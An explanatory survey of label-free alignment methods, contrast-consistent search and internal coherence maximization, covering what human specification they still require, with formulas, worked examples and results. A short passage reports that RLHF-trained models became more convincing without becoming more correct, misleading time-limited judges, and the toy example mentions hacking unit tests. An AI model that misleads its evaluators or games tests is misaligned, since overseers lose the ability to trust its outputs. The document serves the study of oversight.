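# What humans must still specify when AI models are aligned without labels

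## What label-free methods are and what people still supply

A label-free method trains a language model on a task, or extracts answers from it, using only examples that nobody has marked right or wrong. Interest in these methods comes mostly from AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. The standard way to align a language model relies on people judging its answers, which stops working when the answers are too difficult for them to judge. If the model has already learned the relevant concept from its training text, researchers may be able to use that knowledge instead of human judgments.

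Label-free methods don't use labels, meaning marks from outside the model that show which answer to an example is right or preferred. People still decide which concept the model should apply, word the question, fix the possible answers and pick the examples. These decisions, any rules relating the answers, and the method's settings make up its specification. Researchers disagree about whether the specification is a minor preliminary or a form of supervision.

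### From base model to assistant

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next piece of text. Its training text comes largely from the web. For example, Dolma, an openly published collection, contains three trillion tokens (words or chunks of words), 85.3% of them from crawled web pages (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens To Agents*).

A base model continues text rather than answering questions. In an example from Lambert (2025), *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

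People can still get useful work from a base model by prompting it. A zero-shot prompt contains only the task, while a few-shot prompt puts several solved examples first so that the model continues the pattern. To change the model itself, developers fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the classic method for turning a base model into an assistant. OpenAI hired 40 contractors as labellers to write good answers to prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. The labellers also ranked competing outputs for some 33,000 prompts. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which gives an answer a single score predicting how much the labellers would like it. Finally,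 the language model answered 31,000 more prompts, and the researchers used reinforcement learning to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This stage needed no new labels because the reward model scored the answers. The labellers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger. Ouyang and colleagues noted that the model now fitted the preferences of a particular group, mostly the labellers and the researchers themselves.

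Some developers no longer collect new labels. *Rufus-Air* (2026), for example, requires no new human annotation and takes its rewards from an openly available reward model. This is cheaper, but it isn't label-free in the sense used here, because the rewards still come from outside the model being trained. The method is also limited by the reward model, which could not reliably score prompts with complicated constraints.

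### Where labels run short

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) explain why more of the same training may not fix a model's errors. A model trained to imitate human text can reproduce human errors, and one trained to earn high ratings can produce errors that the raters miss. Both kinds of error come from what the training rewards, so a bigger model won't necessarily make fewer of them.

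In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how a model changes when it is trained on human ratings. Judges had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether each output was correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF, the recipe above), the model was no better at the tasks but more convincing. The judges' rate of accepting wrong outputs rose by 24.1% on a question-answering dataset and by 18.3% on programming problems.

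Help from an AI doesn't reliably fix this. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, where a person's second opinion should help most. Participants who saw the AI's suggestions adopted 77% of the correct ones and 61% of the wrong ones. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw AI agents doing programming work. Although they tested the software and looked at its results, they never obtained the evidence needed to reveal a hidden fault, and they felt about equally confident on every task.

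All of these judges worked on problems that somebody else could mark. Extending the results to questions nobody can mark is an extrapolation, though a natural one. The shortage doesn't arise for some tasks, such as mathematics problems with a known final answer, because a program can check the answers, but most tasks have no such check.

### Eliciting instead of teaching

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) starts from the premise that base models already represent concepts such as mathematical correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness. If so, developers would have little to teach, and their job would be elicitation, which means getting a model to use or report knowledge it already has.

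A homework exercise shows how a model can have knowledge but fail to use it. Filan (2026), in *my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, invited readers who knew no Ancient Greek to get Claude Opus 4.6 to complete a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from a beginner's textbook. The model chose sensible words but got some accents wrong, because Greek accents change with the neighbouring words. It evidently knew the rules, since every accent came out right when Filan translated the passage into English and had the model translate it back. Yet according to Filan's *retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* (2026), none of the submissions using Opus 4.6 succeeded, and asking the model to double-check its work seemed to make matters worse. Filan could get the right answer only by knowing what to ask about. Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, completed the exercise correctly on the first attempt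 once Filan had switched on its extended reasoning.

Researchers disagree about how generally this picture holds. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pre-training, and alignment mostly teaches it a format. Lambert has some sympathy with this, and describes an open model whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 after its developers revised only the later training. But Lambert thinks the hypothesis is wrong as stated, and that "extracting" ability describes light fine-tuning better than the heavy reinforcement learning that frontier models now undergo. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) measures how long a program must be to get a given performance out of a model. Models that have had the later training reach the same strong performance with much shorter programs.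 This suggests that an ability can be present in a base model but still take a lot of instruction to reach.

Two label-free methods are contrast-consistent search (CCS), from Burns and colleagues, and internal coherence maximization (ICM), from Wen and colleagues. CCS searches the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes a text, for a pattern that gives opposite verdicts on opposed statements. ICM searches for a set of labels that the base model can easily predict from one another. A related approach uses labels only for easy examples, in the hope that the model then does well on hard ones.

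### One item and the choices behind it

Wen and colleagues test their method on tasks that include grade-school mathematics. In one item, Arnel has ten boxes with the same number of pencils in each. He keeps ten pencils and shares the rest among five friends, who get eight each. A proposed solution reasons that he gave away 40 pencils, so he started with 50 and each box held 5. The text then ends "I think this Claim is", and the model must supply True or False. No label appears anywhere, but people, or programs they ran, had already settled the following.

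| Input | What Wen and colleagues fixed | What they might have fixed instead |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | Mathematical correctness | Clarity of explanation |
| Prompt template (the fixed wording around each example) | "Question", "Claim", then "I think this Claim is" | A direct question: is this claim true? |
| Candidate solutions | Several per problem, sampled from language models | Schoolchildren's attempts |
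| Answer words | True and False | Yes and No |
| Consistency rule (which labels cannot hold together) | Two different answers cannot both be true | No rule at all |
| Dataset | 2,560 solutions to problems from GSM8K, a public collection | Research problems |
| Settings | Base model, number of random labels at the start, weights in the score | Other values of each |
| Test | 2,971 further solutions, scored for accuracy against golden labels | Another measure, or other reference labels |

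Golden labels are the reference labels in a dataset, against which other labels are compared. For the golden labels here, Wen and colleagues had another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, check each solution's intermediate steps as well as its final answer, a decision the prompt template never mentions. A reader who saw only "I think this Claim is" might well accept a solution that reaches the right answer, 5, through a mistake. The researchers had a narrower concept of correctness in mind than the prompt conveys, and the test measures agreement with that narrower concept.

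In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) filtered the same solutions so that each problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, which required knowing which were correct. They also reported AUROC instead of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher score than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

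Evaluating a label-free method can reintroduce labels. CCS sorts statements into two groups without determining which group is the true one. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues score both possible assignments and keep the higher accuracy, which requires test labels, though they also describe a way to choose between the assignments without them. Canavan and colleagues do much the same with AUROC. They also read activations from the layer that gave the best CCS results on the ordinary mathematics problems, a choice that relies on known answers.

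A similar discussion has taken place in computer vision, where Lao (2026) argues in *Position* that unlabelled images still contain a great deal of human supervision, beginning with photographers who put the object in the middle of the frame. The training objective adds more, since many methods teach a model to treat an image and its mirror image as the same thing. This is harmless for most objects, but flipping a road sign can reverse its meaning. Lao wants researchers to declare such assumptions, not abandon them, and proposes a checklist covering the source of the data, the filtering and the invariances people impose.

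### What "irreducible" can mean

Someone who says that human specification is irreducible could be making any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

On one reading, irreducibility means that some specification is logically necessary. Wen and colleagues give a toy example that illustrates this, although they use it for another purpose. Take the claim that lying is more harmless than honesty, and its reverse. Add the claim that hacking unit tests (cheating the checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code, and its reverse. A consistency rule requires each claim and its reverse to get opposite labels. Four labellings satisfy the rule, including the sensible one and its mirror image, in which lying and hacking are the harmless options. The choice among them depends on the word "harmless" and what the base model has learned about how people use it. Farquhar, Varma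 and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove a more general result for CCS, which is that arbitrary features, and not only knowledge, satisfy the consistency structure it relies on. Lao also grants that learning without assumptions is impossible. Irreducibility in this sense is close to certain, but it doesn't tell us whether the necessary specification is one word or a thousand pages.

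A different claim is that today's methods need particular human inputs to work. Researchers can test this by removing the consistency rule or rewording the template and measuring how accuracy changes. The results may differ between datasets, and they can go out of date, as happened when Opus 4.6 needed a person who knew to ask about accents and its successor didn't.

The most important claim for alignment is that the specification contains the hard part of supervision. One way to test this is to ask whether someone who can't judge the answers could still have written the specification. For the pencil problem, a person who can't do arithmetic could write "I think this Claim is" and state that two different answers cannot both be true, but could not have picked out one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. This test is better than counting words, because a short hint can supply what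 was missing. "Check the accents" is tiny next to the whole exercise, but more than 20 submissions lacked it.

### Choosing a concept and applying it

An ordinary label, such as a contractor's mark that the pencil solution is correct, helps to convey which concept the developers care about (correctness, as opposed to neatness or confidence) and also applies that concept to a case. With label-free methods, people still choose the concept, through the specification, but the model applies it.

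The division of labor is clearest when people choose a simple concept and the model applies it to cases that people find hard to judge. Wen and colleagues gave their method, ICM, pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was more likely to be the man's. The question is easy to understand, but human annotators answered it with 60% accuracy. ICM reached about 80%, matching training on golden labels.

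Defining a concept is harder to separate from applying it when the concept is "helpful and harmless". Two people who disagree over which of two replies is more harmless may be applying one concept with unequal skill, or they may have different concepts in mind, and their labels won't show which. People often find out what they meant by a word when they judge hard cases. Wen and colleagues accept that people would still have to write the principles for an assistant and check that the model interprets them as intended. In their forum post, also titled *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, they add that the method gives only limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

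Optimists think that choosing the concept is the small part of the work. In their view, a sentence or two describing the task points the model to a concept it already has, which it then applies in cases where human labels would be wrong or unobtainable. Wen argues in later forum comments that such methods could extend to tasks beyond human ability, and treats this as a separate problem from scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise systems more capable than themselves.

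Sceptics reply that the methods find whatever feature is most prominent in the model, as Farquhar and colleagues concluded from their experiments. Canavan and colleagues add that the usual test datasets are unrealistically easy because no other feature is more prominent than truth, right and wrong examples come in equal numbers, and every question has a definite answer. Sceptics argue that if people have to arrange these conditions, they have done the difficult supervising before the method starts.

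## Contrast-consistent search: finding an answer from paired statements

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), the older of the two label-free methods, relies on a logical rule that people can state without knowing any answers. If a question has a clear answer, "Yes" and "No" can't both be right. Burns and colleagues reasoned that truth must obey this rule inside a language model too and that few other features would, so a search for something that obeys it should have a good chance of finding truth. The search trains a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's activations, and leaves the model itself unchanged.

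### How the method works

CCS starts with a list of yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" A program writes each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The two texts form a contrast pair, and exactly one of them is true. For other tasks, people choose another pair of opposites, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for the tone of a film review.

The researchers run both texts through the model and record the activations at the last token, usually in the last layer. This turns each text into a long list of numbers, written $\phi(x^+)$ for the "Yes" version and $\phi(x^-)$ for the "No" version. The most obvious difference between the two lists comes from the final word, which has nothing to do with truth. To remove it, the researchers average the lists of all the "Yes" texts and subtract that average, $\mu^+$, from each of them. They treat the "No" texts the same way,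 with their own average:

$$\tilde\phi(x^+) = \phi(x^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x^-) = \phi(x^-) - \mu^-$$

The probe multiplies each number in a centred list by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

$$p(x) = \sigma(\theta^T \tilde\phi(x) + b)$$

Here $\theta$ is the list of weights, $b$ is the constant and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, or squeezing function. Burns and colleagues interpret $p(x)$ as the probability that the text is true. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026) applied a variant of CCS to 16 models in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*. They caution that such scores aren't probabilities in the classical sense.

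Training adjusts the weights and the constant to make two penalties small. The consistency loss is zero when the probabilities for the two halves of a pair add up to 1:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = [p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))]^2$$

A probe could satisfy this by giving 0.5 to everything. The confidence loss discourages that, because it is small only when at least one of the two probabilities is close to 0:

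$$L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$$

Suppose the probe assigns a probability of 0.9 to "Are cats mammals? Yes" and 0.2 to "Are cats mammals? No". The consistency loss is (0.9 − (1 − 0.2))² = 0.01. The smaller probability is 0.2, so the confidence loss is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total for the pair is 0.05. A probe that assigned 0.5 to both statements would have a total loss of 0.25, and one that assigned 0 to both would have a total loss of 1.

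Training minimises the average of this total over all pairs. The result depends on the probe's random starting weights, so Burns and colleagues train ten probes and keep the one with the lowest loss, a choice that needs no labels. To answer a question, they average the probability for "Yes" with one minus the probability for "No". In the example this gives ½(0.9 + 0.8) = 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the question goes on the "Yes" side.

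Subtracting the averages also makes the sigmoid's input average exactly $b$ in both groups of training texts, so the probe can't favour "Yes" on every training question, even if "Yes" is always right. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets between the two answers, which they could do only because they had the labels. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* reports that unbalanced training data can make the method fail.

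### What it achieved

In 2022, Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets, whose subjects included product reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common sense. They drew 1,000 examples from each dataset (500 from the smallest), trained on 60% of them and tested on the rest. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because its developers had already trained it on nine of the ten datasets.

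On the other five models, CCS had a mean accuracy of 71.2%. The model's ordinary output, calibrated so that each answer came up half the time, was 67.2% accurate. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%, which Burns and colleagues treat as the ceiling. CCS therefore closed about a quarter of the gap between the calibrated output and the trained probe. On RoBERTa, one of the five models, CCS was about two points less accurate than the calibrated output.

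Burns and colleagues mainly wanted a method that would still work when a model's output was false. They tried to produce false outputs by putting absurd answers at the start of the prompt, such as that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. This result is hard to interpret because a prefix with correct answers had a similar effect. The model may have done worse simply because the prompt was odd.

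Another of their experiments is more convincing. They gave the model DeBERTa product reviews in a format that made its output at the final token fairly uninformative. An adapted way of reading the output got 71.6% right, while CCS got 93.7% using the activations at the same token. So the activations can contain an answer that the output doesn't show. Across the datasets, a probe trained only on Amazon reviews got 71.8% right, about as well as probes trained on each dataset separately. This suggests that CCS wasn't just learning quirks of one task.

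CCS can find an answer only if a probe trained on labels could have found it in the same activations. This requires the model to be able to judge the question and to actually do so while processing the text. Burns and colleagues say it isn't clear when models do this.

CCS did much worse in a later comparison by Wen and colleagues, who ran it with its original settings against their own method, ICM. On TruthfulQA, a collection of questions that invite common misconceptions, CCS scored 63% and ICM 90.9%. On grade-school mathematics, CCS scored 67% and ICM 77%. On choosing the more helpful and harmless of two replies, CCS scored 53% and ICM 68%. The CCS figures are generous because they come from whichever layer of the model gave the best test accuracy. However, ICM also fine-tunes the model on the labels it finds, while CCS only reads a fixed model through a linear probe. The comparison therefore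 shows which whole procedure works better, but not how much of the difference comes from the search rules.

### Any yes/no feature can fit

The first theorem in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* shows that any yes/no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible CCS loss. This refutes the argument for CCS, which was that few features other than truth would have a low loss.

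Any feature that each question either has or lacks can define a probe, whether or not the feature bears on the answer. If $h$ is 1 for questions that have the feature and 0 for those that don't, the probe assigns $h$ to the "Yes" text and $1 - h$ to the "No" text.

1. The consistency loss is $[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 = (h - h)^2 = 0$.
2. One of $h$ and $1 - h$ is always 0, so the smaller is 0 and the confidence loss is 0.
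3. The total is 0. No probe can do better, because both losses are squares.
4. The averaged prediction is $\frac{1}{2}[h + (1 - (1 - h))] = h$, so the probe's answers reproduce the feature exactly.

For instance, the feature might be whether the question contains a digit:

| Question | Right answer | $h$ | $p$ for "Yes" | $p$ for "No" | Loss | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No |
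| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Is 2 + 2 = 4? | Yes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes |

The probe has a perfect loss and gets one answer out of three right. Reversing all its answers would only bring it to two. The construction works for any set of answers whatever, so for 1,000 questions there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible answer sheets, all with the same perfect loss. (A real probe's sigmoid never quite reaches 0 or 1, but it can come as close as one likes.)

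Real probes are imperfect, and the second theorem shows that truth has no advantage among imperfect probes either. For any probe, and any yes/no answers to the questions, there is another probe that gives those answers and has exactly the same loss. The new probe keeps the original's probabilities on questions where the original already gives the wanted answer. On the rest, it replaces both probabilities with one minus themselves. For example, the pair 0.9 and 0.2 becomes 0.1 and 0.8, and the averaged prediction moves from 0.85 to 0.15.

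The consistency loss stays at 0.01 after this change, but the original confidence loss falls from 0.04 to 0.01 because it rewards probabilities near 0 and ignores those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues consider this bias unmotivated and prove the second theorem for a corrected version. The corrected loss squares the smallest of $p(x^+)$, $p(x^-)$, $1 - p(x^+)$ and $1 - p(x^-)$, which in the example is 0.1 both before and after the change.

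As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, neither theorem shows which probe training will find, or even that a linear probe could compute the feature in question. The second gap matters because detecting a single property may not be enough. Both halves of the pair about 2 + 2 contain digits, so a probe that simply detected digits would give both a value close to 1, and its consistency loss would also be close to 1. To get a low loss, it would have to detect a combination: a digit together with "Yes", or no digit together with "No".

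*Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) explains how a linear probe could learn the wrong feature. Models appear to represent some combinations of two features as directions of their own, so a feature that both halves of a pair share can leak into the difference between them. CCS often learned the wrong feature when Farquhar and colleagues added irrelevant words or a character's opinion to the prompts.

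The theorems remove the logical argument for CCS but don't show that it must fail. Some months earlier, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had found that CCS sometimes learned features uncorrelated with truth, and had argued that consistency alone can't identify truth. Whether CCS finds truth in a given case depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, and nobody has a general reason to expect these to favour truth.

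### How much of the work the pairs do

If the consistency rule doesn't single out truth, much of CCS's better-than-chance accuracy seems to come from the contrast pairs. Burns and colleagues also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which data vary most. They applied it to the differences between the centred activations of the two halves of each pair, then split the questions at zero along that direction. This method uses neither of the CCS losses, yet it scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Another simple method, which looks for a direction along which the differences form two clusters, scored 70.2%. CCS could sometimes do well after training on a single contrast pair, which also suggests that the direction is easy to find once the pairs exist.

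Farquhar and colleagues compared the answers of CCS and PCA question by question. Two methods can agree often just because both are usually right. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on 68% of yes/no questions. In every case the researchers examined, CCS and PCA agreed more often than independent errors would predict. The researchers conclude that the consistency condition has little effect.

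That conclusion needs a qualification, because PCA on the differences isn't free of the logic either. Let $X$ and $Y$ be the scores of the two halves of a pair along some direction. After centring, as Laurito and colleagues show,

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = E[X^2] + E[Y^2] - 2E[XY]$$

The first two terms are large when the scores are far from zero, which resembles confidence. The last term adds to the total when $X$ and $Y$ have opposite signs, which resembles consistency. Someone who writes opposed statements and subtracts one from the other has already put a version of the rule into the data, so adding it again as a loss changes little.

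Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes with each loss alone. They used Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS performs well, with 30 random starts for each. Across the datasets, mean accuracy ranged from 87% to 100% with both losses, from 81% to 100% with only the confidence loss, and from 60% to 70% with only the consistency loss. The consistency loss, which expresses the rule about "Yes" and "No", was therefore the less important of the two. They found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions along which the activations vary a lot. When people have made the pairs well, such a direction is often the one they were looking for.

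But CCS sometimes outperforms PCA. When Schouten and Bloem read the activations at the full stop after the answer instead of at the answer, PCA scored between 51% and 56% on three datasets where CCS typically scored between 92% and 98%. In those cases, the largest variation in the differences was unrelated to truth, and the CCS losses helped.

Their work also shows that CCS can fail when the halves of each pair differ in more than truth. In COPA, a dataset about everyday causes and effects, the model must choose the more plausible of two possible causes or effects of an event. CCS usually did little better than guessing. Schouten and Bloem looked at the direction in which the halves of the pairs differed most consistently, and found that it tracked whether an event was pleasant, with guests going hungry at one end and guests being gracious at the other. A second direction predicted the right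 answer with 70% accuracy, so information about the answer was present, but the pairs differed more strongly in pleasantness than in truth.

So people who use CCS have to write pairs in which truth is the main thing that changes. For an ordinary yes/no question, they can do this without knowing the answer because the pair includes both answers, which is an advantage over labelling. But DBpedia, one of the original ten datasets, sorts texts into 14 topics. Farquhar and colleagues describe how the researchers reduced these to two options by pairing the correct topic with a random wrong one, which required knowing the correct topic for every text. Unclassified texts would require another way to narrow down the options.

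### Which side means "true"

CCS doesn't determine which of its two groups is the true one, because both formulas treat the two halves of a pair alike. Swapping the two values in the first example gives "Are cats mammals? Yes" 0.2 and the "No" version 0.9. The loss is still 0.05, but the probe now puts the question on the "No" side. Swapping the values in every pair turns a good set of answers into its exact opposite without changing the loss.

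Burns and colleagues, and later Wen and colleagues, used test labels to keep the better assignment. This slightly inflates the scores of weak probes, because no probe can score below 50%, and random guesses on 400 questions would score about 52% on average. For a good probe, the choice supplies only one bit of information per test set, but the wrong choice would turn a score of 71% into 29%.

A person could work out which side means "true" from a few questions they can answer, such as the one about cats, without judging any hard ones. This assumes that the same side means "true" for both easy and hard questions.

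Burns and colleagues describe a way to tell which side of the probe means "true" without any labels. Suppose the probe puts "Cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" on opposite sides. If it has found truth, one statement is true and the other is false, but the probe's output doesn't show which. Joining the two with "and" must therefore make a false statement, and joining them with "or" must make a true one. The researchers could pass these combined statements through the model and the probe. The side where the "and" statements land is the false side.

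They say this is possible in principle if the model can handle such combinations. The probe, trained without labels on simple statements, would also have to work on statements joined by "and", and there is some reason to doubt that it would. Even probes trained with labels can fail when "not" is added to a statement. Levinstein and Herrmann trained such probes on plain statements about several subjects, using a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. Probes reading the last layer judged scientific facts with 83% accuracy. On negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 41%, which is worse than guessing. Training on the plain versions of the same facts, plus negated statements about companies, raised it only to 53%.

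The conjunction rule also can't show whether the probe has found truth or somebody's opinion. A character who accepts one statement and rejects another should reject the two joined by "and", so a probe that tracked the character's beliefs would pass too. Farquhar and colleagues expect methods with further consistency rules to have the same problem, because a capable model can represent what many different people believe. Other kinds of probes have trouble with it as well. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight existing probes on models playing characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists, and many failed to flag the falsehoods reliably.

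## Internal coherence maximization: searching for labels that predict one another

CCS relies on a consistency rule that many features can satisfy. Internal coherence maximization (ICM) also has a consistency rule, but adds the requirement that each label be easy to predict from all the others. Wen and colleagues present this requirement as an answer to this weakness in CCS. ICM uses only the probabilities that a base model gives to "True" and "False" as the next word, not the model's activations.

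### Scoring a set of labels

Suppose every example in a set has a provisional label. To check one label, a program hides it, puts all the other examples and their labels into a prompt, and adds the example in question at the end. It then reads off the probability that the base model gives to the hidden label. The program does this for every example and adds up the logarithms:

$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i))$$

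Here $D$ is the labelled set, $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is its label and $P_\theta$ is the probability the base model assigns. Wen and colleagues call the total "mutual predictability". It can't exceed 0, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive. A total close to 0 means that the model can predict each label from the others, which suggests that all the labels reflect a single concept the model already has.

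Labels can also be predictable for an uninteresting reason. If every example in the prompt says "True", the model will probably continue with another "True". The second part of the score therefore counts contradictions:

$$\mathcal{I}(D) = \sum_i \sum_j c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j)$$

The function $c$ is 1 when two labels break the consistency rule and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K and TruthfulQA, the rule is that two different answers to a question cannot both be true. On Alpaca, a collection of user requests with two replies each, "A is better than B" contradicts "B is better than A". The full score is

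$$U(D) = \alpha \cdot \mathcal{P}_\theta(D) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

where $\alpha$ sets how much predictability counts relative to contradictions. Wen and colleagues start with 50 and sometimes lower it to 20 or 30 when the search rejects too many labels. They judge this from the speed of the search, without looking at any correct answers.

### Four statements and sixteen labellings

The toy example about harmlessness shows what each part of the score contributes. It has four statements:

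1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Each of the four statements can be true or false, which gives 2⁴ = 16 labellings. A rule that a claim and its reverse cannot both be true would leave nine, because both could still be false. Wen and colleagues require the two labels to differ, which assumes there are no ties and leaves four labellings.

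In two of the four labellings, the verdicts on lying and hacking disagree. In one of these, lying is harmful and hacking is harmless, and it's hard to think of a concept that would lead anyone to expect the second verdict from the first. The other two labellings are coherent. One is the sensible labelling, in which honesty and correct code are the harmless options, and the other is its reverse, in which they are the harmful ones.

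| Step | Labellings left | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Write four statements, each true or false | 16 | People |
| Require opposite labels for a claim and its reverse | 4 | People |
| Keep the labels that predict one another | 2 | The base model |
| Apply the word "harmless" | 1 | People choose the word, and the base model supplies its meaning |

ICM doesn't carry out the last two steps separately, since mutual predictability covers both. Suppose, using invented numbers, that after seeing the other three labels, the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 in the sensible set, 0.7 in the mirror image and 0.3 in the mixed sets. The sums of the four logarithms are then −0.42, −1.43 and −4.82. The sensible set scores highest, but its lead over the mirror image comes entirely from the word "harmless". If somebody replaced that word with "harmful" in all four statements, the mirror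 image should score highest instead.

The example is too small to show how much the method depends on the base model. With 1,000 pairs of opposed statements instead of two, the rule would still allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ labellings, and the base model would determine which one is selected.

### How the search runs

No program could score every labelling of a real dataset, so ICM builds up a good one step by step:

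1. **Start.** The program picks eight examples, labels them at random and repairs any contradictions.
2. **Choose an example.** It draws another example, which may already have a label. It is much more likely (by a factor of 100, for instance) to draw an unlabelled example that the consistency rule connects to a labelled one.
3. **Label it.** The example gets whichever label the base model finds more probable, given all the other labels.
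4. **Repair contradictions.** If the new label clashes with an old one, the program tries the combinations of the two labels that obey the rule and picks the one with the best score.
5. **Accept or reject.** The program compares the score of the new set with that of the old one, then returns to step 2.

The search starts with random labels on some examples because the base model needs examples to infer the task. Wen and colleagues found that the model did little better than chance without any. Starting with labels on every example, whether random or the model's own first guesses, often left the search stuck on a poor set of labels.

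In the first version of the paper, Wen and colleagues illustrate the repair step with a set that wrongly labels "5 + 5 = 8" as true and rightly labels "3 + 4 = 7" as true. The program draws "5 + 5 = 10" and labels it true, which contradicts the label on "5 + 5 = 8". It then compares two sets, one in which only 8 is a correct answer to 5 + 5 and one in which only 10 is. The second fits better with "3 + 4 = 7", so the program relabels "5 + 5 = 8" as false. If the program decided whether to accept the new label before making this repair, it might reject a correct label just for contradicting an earlier error.

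The last step is based on simulated annealing, a search technique named after the slow cooling of metal. The program always accepts a change that raises the score. It accepts a change that lowers the score with probability $\exp(\Delta/T)$, where $\Delta$ is the (negative) change in score and $T$ is a "temperature" that starts at 10 and falls as the search goes on. With the published settings, a 5-point drop has a 61% chance of acceptance at the first step and about a 6% chance at the hundredth. Early on, this lets the search leave a bad arrangement of labels even if the score must first drop slightly. In runs with 128 examples, the search took between 2.0 and 3.9 steps per example, depending on the dataset.

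When the search is over, the labels can serve as examples in a prompt or as training data for fine-tuning.

*Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the first version of the paper by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, lists long inputs as a limitation because all the labelled examples have to fit into one prompt. The January 2026 version adds a variant that fine-tunes the model instead of prompting it. The model first labels everything. The program then divides the examples into groups, keeping together any that the rule connects. For each group, it fine-tunes a copy of the model on the labels of all the other groups and has that copy relabel the group. Where labels clash, the program keeps the one the copy is most confident about and changes the rest to match. It then merges the groups, trains the model on the result and starts again. Wen and colleagues used this variant to train an assistant based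 on Claude 4 Sonnet.

### Results on the main benchmarks

The table shows test accuracy, in per cent and averaged over three runs, for Llama 3.1 base models fine-tuned on labels from different sources.

| | GSM8K | TruthfulQA | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model judges | Solutions to grade-school mathematics problems | Answers to questions that invite misconceptions | Which of two replies is more helpful and harmless |
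| Model size (parameters) | 8 billion | 70 billion | 70 billion |
| Training examples | 2,560 | 2,560 | 2,048 |
| Test examples | 2,971 | 1,000 | 933 |
| ICM labels | 77.0 | 90.9 | 68.0 |
| Golden labels | 78.1 | 92.0 | – |
| Human labels | – | – | 65.5 |
| Labels from GPT-4o | 75.1 | 81.9 | 65.2 |

On the first two datasets, ICM came within 1.1 points of golden labels, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. Without examples in the prompt, the base models had scored about 48% on GSM8K, 60% on TruthfulQA and 50% on Alpaca. Although GPT-4o is a larger commercial model trained extensively on human feedback, its labels gave worse results than ICM's on all three datasets.

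In the Alpaca comparison, the human labels for training came from one annotator per example, while the test labels were majority votes among four. ICM therefore beat single-annotator labels, which is little evidence that it would beat more careful labelling. The TruthfulQA figure may be somewhat too high, because the consistency rule for that dataset used its golden labels.

Wen and colleagues write that they were at first very sceptical of their results, which were so close to those from training on the real labels. They reran the experiment from a file with the labels removed, and one of them independently reproduced the findings on a Claude model with different code.

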